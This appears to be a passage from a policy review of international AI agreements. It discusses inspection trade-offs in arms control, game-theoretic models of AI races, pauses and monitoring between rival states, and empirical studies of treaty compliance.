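Rules can outlast the interests behind them partly because a law creates people with a stake in keeping it. An agency hires specialists whose careers depend on its work. Companies that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too. Opponents also have to assemble a majority for repeal. Krasner, writing about sovereignty, finds that the mechanisms that lock institutions in place are weaker between states than within well-established domestic political systems. A treaty could gain some of that domestic protection if its members wrote it into national law, because a new government would then have to overcome opposition at home before it could leave.

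These defenders can protect an agency's budget more easily than its willingness to act against a national champion. The European Union's AI Act shows both the strength and the limits of a domestic law. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems rather than repealing them, which fits Keohane's expectation that regimes "tend to evolve rather than to die". In the meantime, companies don't have to carry out those duties.

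### How much inspection a rival can accept

Repeated dealing depends on catching breaches, but states often refuse the inspections that would catch more of them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this refusal with a model in which one state might secretly arm and another wants to monitor it. In the model, a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to assure the second state that the first is complying, but not so much that the second state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

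The first requirement can be written as

δ[q + (1 − q)m]V ≥ δqG − x.

Here q is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and m is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. V is the surplus from the deal, as in Powell's model. G is how much better off the first state would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught and punished, and x is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

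Let δ be 0.9, V be 2, G be 5 and x be 0.05. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of succeeding in one period, monitors need to catch at least 34% of the efforts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success rises to 30%, they need to catch 60%. Technical progress that makes a breakout faster therefore increases the inspection a deal needs.

Now suppose that inspectors good enough to catch more than half would also learn how to sabotage the sites they visited. The inspecting state cannot credibly promise never to use that knowledge, so the inspected state refuses anything above 50%. The deal is possible in the 20% case but not in the 30% case. Coe and Vaynman also prove in an appendix that, without a deal, a state stays closed even if everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a hidden program.

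The model implies that if inspection carried no such danger, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But this holds only if there is a surplus and one side can compensate the other out of it, so even perfect monitoring cannot solve a participation problem by itself.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races, which together account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it would not accept fully transparent inspections. The office that hid those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

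Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspectors, and British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared Britain was. In the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of intermediate-range missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The superpowers reached agreement in 1987, after negotiators devised narrower inspections. These included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

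The documents are good evidence that governments worried about this trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. For example, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. In a later article, Vaynman and a different coauthor attribute it to a change in the missiles, which had come to look less like civilian space rockets. Both explanations concern monitoring, but they would lead negotiators to look for different things today.

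### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the observation that nearly every weapon technology also has civilian uses. Technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell the military and civilian versions apart, and in how widely they are used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is used everywhere.

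They classify 24 technologies in this way and compare the results of attempts to control them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed on limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed on limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: attempts at arms control failed |

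Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone". The one agreement they find there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Satellites provide their best evidence because they moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, as their uses multiplied. The superpowers then failed three times to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. They signed the SALT II missile treaty during the first of those failures and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles during the third, so hostility between them cannot easily explain why the anti-satellite talks failed while the missile talks succeeded. Another possible explanation is that states least want to give up technologies with many uses, in which case some of these talks might have failed even with perfect inspection.

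AI does badly on both dimensions. Its military and civilian uses are entangled, and any sign of a system's purpose is likely to be buried in its code. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that international controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward might be tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but it would be of little use against a decisive breakout or the loss of control over an AI system.

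Their pessimism applies most clearly to rules that ban military AI and allow civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to limit armored forces. The ban would have been easy to monitor, but it would have sacrificed the economic benefits of cars and trucks. A broad cap on AI likewise makes cheating easier to detect but requires participants to give up more of AI's economic benefits. That lowers C and may make it harder to get them to join at all.

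Inspectors would still have to enter data centers that also handle unrelated commercial and government work. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust that spies had not infiltrated it. Better remote sensing would reduce the need for visits, and chips that report limited facts about their own use might too.

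### Predictions for a widening and a closing gap

Institutionalists can explain away almost any result by saying that the rules have not yet caught up with the change in power. Slow change alone doesn't distinguish their argument from realism, since Gilpin, a realist, also expects rules that are hard to revise to lag behind power. A better test compares several rules that face the same shift in power.

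If the gap widens, institutionalists should expect the leader to try to amend a rule before leaving it, and to stick longest with rules that have working inspectorates and are tied to other agreements it values. A leader that dropped an old, well-connected rule as quickly as a new, isolated one would be evidence against them. Ikenberry's argument leads to a more demanding prediction, that a leader should offer more restraint as others fear it more. If a leader shut out inspectors as its lead grew and met no extra resistance, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

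A closing gap between leader and follower resembles the situation Keohane tried to explain, in which cooperation continues after one state has lost its dominance. If he is right, the rule should survive as long as both sides still prefer it to a race. The follower should use its new strength to seek changes within the existing institution, because building another would be hard. If it instead built a rival institution soon after catching up, the difficulty of replacing an institution would matter less than Keohane thinks.

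The strongest evidence against institutionalism would be the collapse of a well-monitored rule while both sides still stood to lose from a race, because the theory implies that such a rule is the easiest kind for institutions to sustain. A collapse after R has risen above C would be much weaker evidence, because Keohane never claimed that a regime alone could keep a government compliant when it had a better option.

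## Models of AI agreements between a leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI developers who can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. When every developer's capabilities are public, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is, which makes close races the most dangerous.

The developers in that model have no agreement to keep or break. Newer models let rivals restrain themselves and are used to work out when that restraint would last. Their inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the payoffs, the cost of inspections or the risk of losing control of an AI system. The dates and thresholds below therefore show how an agreement could fail, but they are not forecasts.

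### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work, would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses puts safety first, but it can still win the contest later. The result depends on five quantities:

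- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, H, compares that harm with the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1. Roussel and colleagues write it as C, but it is a cost and has nothing to do with the payoff C from mutual compliance.
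- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins anyway.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgment based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of responding AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

Racing gives a state an edge over a rival that pauses. The size of this edge is B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

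H ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1,

where P(lose) is its chance of losing if both pause. A state that will probably win anyway gains little by cutting corners. One that will probably lose gains much more, so only a greater fear of disaster will hold it back.

If W and B are both 1, σ is 0.15 and the threshold is about 4.21 × P(lose) − 1. At parity, each state has an even chance of losing, so both pause if H is at least 1.11. If the gap widens until the follower's chance of losing is 0.8, its threshold rises to about 2.37. The leader's threshold falls below zero, which means it would join a pause even if losing control did it no harm. In this model, a wider gap therefore makes the follower more likely than the leader to defect.

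A second threshold determines whether a state would pause while its rival raced:

H ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1.

At parity, the threshold is 3.87 for both states. With the wider gap, it is 0.95 for the leader and 6.79 for the follower. The two thresholds together produce four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the states do | Range of H at parity | Range of H when the follower's chance of losing is 0.8 |
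|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.11 | Below 0.95 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 0.95 to 2.37 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.11 to 3.87 | Does not occur |
| Harmony | Both pause | Above 3.87 | Above 2.37 |

The wider gap therefore makes a mutual pause possible only at a higher H, 2.37 instead of 1.11. But at that point the pause is also assured, whereas at parity the states might still race out of mistrust until H reaches 3.87.

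Diplomacy that builds confidence could make the difference in the trust outcome. It can't help with subversion, because the follower races even when it is certain that the leader will pause. When H is 1, for example, the follower gets 0.28 by racing against a paused leader, 0.20 if both pause and 0.02 if both race. The threat of an open race would deter the follower if it were credible, but the leader gets slightly more by staying paused (0.535) than by joining the race (0.530), so the follower has no reason to believe that the leader would race in response.

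The leader can also compensate the follower for joining an agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a self-enforcing pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

The thresholds are sensitive to the inputs. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the parity threshold for joining a pause falls from 1.11 to 0.47. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it from 1.59 to 0.76, because developers are less tempted to cut corners when luck matters more. Reducing the risk that racing leads to a loss of control from 15% to 5% raises the threshold to 1.83.

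Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see H as higher. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded afterward. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government's H is nearer to 1 or to 3. The polls surveyed Americans, but the model implies that China's view of the danger matters more if the United States leads.

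### How long both sides can afford to watch each other

The states in that model choose only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause month by month, starting with how long a leader could stop before the follower caught up.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If δ is that monthly share and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, the simplest version of the model gives a catch-up time of

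ln(1 + u) / δ months.

Gan adopts two judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower is about six months behind, and it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the follower did all its own research, it would catch up in six months. Together, the two judgments imply that diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. Because that percentage is derived from the 12-month judgment, it can't be used as evidence for that judgment.

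If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret program that starts later therefore moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two years.

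If the leader can restart its program immediately, this catch-up time is its response window. The window shrinks even while both sides comply and the visible gap between them stays the same. In Powell's condition, by contrast, the agreement breaks down because bargaining power shifts.

### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan gives both countries the same payoffs: 2.5 for mutual compliance (C), 3.2 for a successful breakout (T), 1.0 for an open race (R) and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances (S). The countries agree on a monitoring intensity m, the rate per month at which monitors would detect a secret program. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m.

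The monitors detect a breakout within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Under the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, that probability must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The minimum monitoring that deters is therefore

m = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w.

Compliance is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. This maximum equals the minimum when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the actual window is shorter, deterring a breakout requires a higher m than either country will accept.

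| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the minimum monitoring (27m) | Value of complying after that cost | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.862 | 1.638 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.009 | 1.491 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.201 | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.456 | 1.044 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.801 | 0.699 | No |

Cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. At month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would reduce the value of complying to 0.699, less than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The Plan A proposal includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in this example.

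Deterrence in this model also leaves a high risk that cheating would succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid the maximum for monitoring from the first day, a breakout would have about a 51% chance of success. Those odds might be acceptable if both governments knew the payoffs exactly, but if one overestimated its gain from a breakout, this level of monitoring might not deter it.

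### What moves the date

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both carry out matched safety research | 25.5 |
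| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never starts |

Of these changes, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation the most. The calculation stops applying at 31.8 months because so little of the 36-month pause then remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

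The agreement shortens by about four months for each month it would take the leader to restart its program. A government could reduce this delay by keeping staff and data centers ready, but its rival might struggle to tell this from preparation for a breakout.

Under matched safety research, both countries promise to do the same amount of safety work and let each other verify it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Cutting the game's risk under mutual compliance by the same proportion raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then has less to gain from cheating and more to gain from monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The agreement still lasts longer than in the original example if verifying the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

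A follower with more compute of its own catches up sooner, which leaves less time for an agreement. It depends less on the leader, and its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the original price of monitoring, but one could at half that price, because the critical window would be 3.45 months.

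When rivals are level in both capability and compute, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead. The consequences depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, the window is too short from the first day.

How long an agreement lasts depends on how fast compute grows. One that also limited purchases of new chips should last longer, because a secret program that started late would have less additional hardware to use.

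### Assumptions behind the clock

Gan's follower cheats only if the leader's threat to restart is not credible or comes too late. With the payoffs above, the threat is credible because racing (1.0) is better for the leader than waiting (0.6). Gan also tries the much higher risks from the underlying simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

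The belief that a race would be ruinous weakens the threat that enforces an agreement between states, as in Roussel and colleagues' subversion outcome. This complicates the hopeful argument that states with that belief will cooperate.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself. But if the leader waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated, the leader would still be the first to reach the most advanced AI in the simulation, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's breakout matters in this example only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to launch a crippling cyberattack.

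Finally, the price of monitoring includes money and staff but leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman consider those secrets a main reason states refuse inspections. If they are right, halving the cost of inspectors and sensors would extend a real agreement by less than it does in the table.

### A leader that must let its rival catch up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study restraint that makes the leader lose its lead, whereas a leader that complies with Gan's pause keeps it. They model two profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

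Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises.

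The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Let λ be the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risk does.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that are level cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing can be stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not.

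With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth to stay within its pace.

Suppose one firm is ahead and has just reached the safety line. Under the pacing arrangement, it slows down while the follower advances at full speed until the two are level. The follower's speed adds no danger because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Both firms then advance with safety research.

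The leader's willingness to do this depends on the size of its lead and what it expects afterward. The table uses the same α, β and g, with a λ of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Payoffs are relative to the leader's current profits. A lead of 1 is what a firm gains in one unit of time at full speed.

| What the leader does | Payoff with a lead of 0.1 | Payoff with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 0.345 | 0.345 |
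| Slows down, and both firms pace once level | 0.370 | 0.337 |
| Slows down, and both firms race once level | 0.340 | 0.334 |

A leader that trusts the follower to pace afterward slows down if its lead is small, but prefers to race if its lead is large, because it would lose too much while waiting. The break-even lead is about 0.29 under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. A greater danger would solve this participation problem, because once λ exceeds the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety line does better by slowing down whatever the size of its lead.

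If the leader is already far beyond what safety research can handle, it races forever, even in the pacing arrangement. A pause would take too long to restore safety, and the existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. This suggests that the leader might reject a rule it would have accepted a few years earlier.

### Secret progress and public capabilities

AI companies often have stronger systems in house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a version of their model in which rivals see new capabilities only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps after its rival notices and responds.

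Pacing fails at any delay if λ is below the lower cutoff and survives any delay if λ is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, the delay can be no more than about 0.61 units of time, which is enough to build a hidden lead of about 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems.

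However, faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop, and that learn only after a random delay whether a rival has stopped. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever. Slightly faster detection can then prevent an early stop, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

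*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when rivals can see each other's strength, whereas the results above concern whether they can see each other's restraint. In the model, two states with no agreement each decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the better performer is more likely to win.

If the better performer is almost certain to win and both states know the gap, the leader's safety level is

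Δ / η, up to a maximum of 1.

Here η is enmity, or how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. It ranges from just above 0 to 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a two-in-three chance of disaster if it wins. At the same enmity, it takes no risk once the gap is 0.9 or more. Armstrong and colleagues found the same rule.

Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information generally increases the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect depends on decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. In their example, publishing both states' capabilities is safer than keeping them private when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous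 above that. A decisiveness of 6 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that it was behind, but the United States built missiles rapidly instead of giving up. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its satellite program. The model can account for both reactions, but the researchers chose the cases to illustrate it, so the cases do not test it.

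In an AI agreement, transparency about capabilities can therefore have different effects from transparency about compliance. Suppose two governments published their best test results, but neither could verify that the other had stopped training. If the results showed that they were nearly level, and a small lead was decisive, publishing them might make the race more dangerous. Evidence that the rival is complying does not create that pressure to race, although it may come too slowly to be useful.

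### Why the models disagree about a wider gap

Across the models, restraint is easier when winning matters less, whether that is represented by a lower W or by lower enmity. Gan finds that progress in safety research also helps, as do Fudenberg and Koh. But the models' results on the gap conflict.

| Model | Effect of a wider gap | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The leader takes more care, if the gap is public | The follower has little hope of winning, so the leader need not cut corners |
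| Roussel and colleagues | The leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less | A mutual pause preserves the leader's better odds |
| Gan | The leader has longer to answer a breakout | The follower must close the gap before its breakout is decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh | At moderate risk, the leader becomes less willing to slow down | The follower catches up while the leader slows |

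Much of the conflict comes from how the rule affects the lead. If both sides freeze, much as they would under a treaty that stopped all frontier training on the same day, the leader keeps its advantage and the follower has the stronger reason to cheat. If only the leader has to slow down, it loses its advantage by complying and has the stronger reason to leave. A cap set at the leader's current level would have a similar effect, because the follower could keep growing until it reached the cap.

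The models also differ in whether a party can be better off without the rule. Gan assumes that C is greater than R for both countries. The same ordering follows from Roussel and colleagues' setup, because when both states race, their speed advantages cancel out and only the added danger remains. Their model also places no value on getting the benefits of AI sooner. Neither model can therefore show a leader abandoning a rule because it would prefer an open race, so their optimistic results about leaders should carry little weight on that question. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a large enough lead does abandon the rule for that reason.

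A wider gap may also change what each side expects from a race. In Gan's main example, the two countries have equal shares of control whether they race or cooperate. If the leader's share rises to 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the critical window grows from 6.89 to 8.94 months. A larger lead would then have to give the leader about two more months to respond for the agreement to last as long as before. Gan treats the size of the lead and the shares of control as separate inputs, so the model cannot show which effect would be stronger.

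Hostility between the leader and the follower could also affect restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between leader and follower reduces the danger when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high. The six-month gap between the United States and China could therefore make restraint easier or harder, depending on how hostile the two governments are and whether the rule would let China catch up.

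## Statistical studies of treaty compliance and withdrawal

Governments have signed enough treaties for researchers to count how often they break or leave them. States keep most of their treaties and seldom punish each other for lapses. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue from this record that most violations are not deliberate. The treaty may be vague, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic and political conditions may change. They recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and enough openness that would-be cheats expect to be caught. Political scientists call this view the managerial school because it treats noncompliance as a problem to manage rather than an offense to punish.

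If the managerial school is right, an AI agreement mainly needs clear definitions and competent inspectors, and could do without most of the threats that sustain agreements in the formal models.

### Easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties, but not that this shows enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She finds that orchestras in her district, which have lost most of their rehearsals, make about as many mistakes at concerts as those in a district that kept them, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

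The equivalent of musical difficulty is depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues use a tariff example to show why depth calls for enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff when they have no treaty. Both gain if both cut, but each does better still if only the other one cuts. A country that cheats collects T for one period, and then both return to high tariffs for n periods. In the notation used earlier, with payoffs counted per period, cheating does not pay if

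T − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)(C − R).

When δ is 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of two periods. Even if the countries punish cheating forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is 37.19%.

The threat of punishment can support only a limited tariff cut because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In Downs and colleagues' payoff formula, for tariffs near the starting level, the temptation (T − C) rises with the square of the cut. Doubling the cut therefore quadruples the temptation but less than doubles the benefit. The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for endless punishment, so a punishment ten times as heavy supports a cut at most about seven times as deep. The payoffs are invented, so 37.19% is not an estimate for any real treaty.

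The historical evidence is suggestive. Most of the arms agreements that the United States has signed since 1945 required little. SALT II, for instance, allowed strategic nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The missile and troop cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War were deeper, but nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have built without them if it had survived. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as agreements became deeper. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) lowered more barriers than earlier rounds had, and it also ended an accused government's power to veto retaliation.

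One of the managerial school's favorite cases is ambiguous. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, which fits the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because both things changed at once, we can't tell from this case which one improved compliance.

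### Depth and enforcement in 50 environmental agreements

In a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) tests the link between depth and enforcement more systematically, using all 50 multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and had the United States as a signatory. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only nonbinding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or similar procedure. Downs and two coauthors scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

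That is a strong relationship, but the depth score is crude, as Downs admits. It measures how much behavior changed after a treaty was signed, including any change that would have happened anyway. Since only ten agreements named a sanction, the result depends heavily on those ten. The correlation also cannot show whether enforcement made deep cooperation possible or whether governments that already meant to change their behavior saw little risk in agreeing to penalties.

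Downs also argues that the rarity of punishment by treaty bodies, which managerialists cite, does not show that the threat of punishment is irrelevant. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so punishment would also be rare if the threat were effective.

Weak penalties may also be deliberate. Downs suggests that governments kept the penalties under GATT, the WTO's predecessor, high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough that they could still cheat in a bad recession, when protecting an industry would win the most votes. Legislators who expect to need an exception for a national AI champion have the same reason to keep fines low. Developers could comply with such a law almost perfectly for years before anyone tested it.

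### What signing adds

Compliance with a treaty may be high because the treaty constrains the states that join it, or because it screens them, so that only states that were going to comply anyway join. The best-known attempt to distinguish these explanations examines Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

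von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries began behaving like signatories well before they signed. Over roughly the last four years before signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged this pattern, because it usually urged a country to sign only after the country had removed most of its restrictions.

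Researchers can adjust for wealth or growth, but not for a trait like a government's private commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore jointly estimated three equations for which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments and which nonsignatories do. Countries that were more likely to sign than their circumstances would predict were also less likely than predicted to restrict payments, which suggests that a hidden trait influenced both. Von Stein could then use the equations to estimate how an average nonsignatory would have behaved if it had signed. Such a country resembles a developer that dislikes a rule but is bound by it.

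On this estimate, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concludes that if the conditions that led a state to sign later change, the commitment itself does little to constrain it.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that made political sacrifices to ratify has more to lose by breaking its commitment, even if it meant to comply from the start. They also argue that von Stein's statistical method is unsound and that most of the drop from 27 points to 13 has nothing to do with selection. Much of it comes from a different way of accounting for the time since a country last had restrictions.

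| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simmons's original study | Up to 27 |
| The original model, with time handled in von Stein's way | 12.4 |
| von Stein's model, with the correction for hidden selection | 12.9 |
| von Stein's model, without that correction | 16.4 |
| Simmons and Hopkins's matched countries | 24.2 |

For the last row, Simmons and Hopkins paired signatories with nonsignatories that had similar economies, records of restrictions, and policies on trade and capital. The estimate is for the year after signing and is based on fewer than 50 signatories, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points. Matching is also reliable only if no hidden differences remain within the pairs, an assumption von Stein disputes.

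Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger argument about method. When they reran von Stein's model without any correction for selection, the effect still almost vanished in the second year, probably because countries that had gone that long without restrictions seldom brought them back. So the fading effect is weak evidence that the treaty lost its force. But in their rerun, the estimated effect among countries that had restrictions the year before was about 14 points for the average signatory and 10 for the average nonsignatory. The treaty seems to have done least for the countries least inclined to join. Neither side followed a group of signatories whose interests later turned against the rule.

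### Treaties with measurable effects

Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled research on treaties of every kind. According to the lead researcher, writing on the Democracy Without Borders website, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's impact. They combined the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties more effective.

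That result supports Downs. Another result supports the managerial school, because the treaties that worked seem to have worked more through socialization and shared norms than through slower legal processes.

Such a review inherits the problems of the studies it includes. Article VIII belongs to finance, one of the two fields with the best results, yet specialists using the same data estimate its effect at anywhere from 12 to 27 points. A review also covers only treaties whose effects researchers have tried to measure, and 224 studies can have examined only a small fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

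### How often states leave

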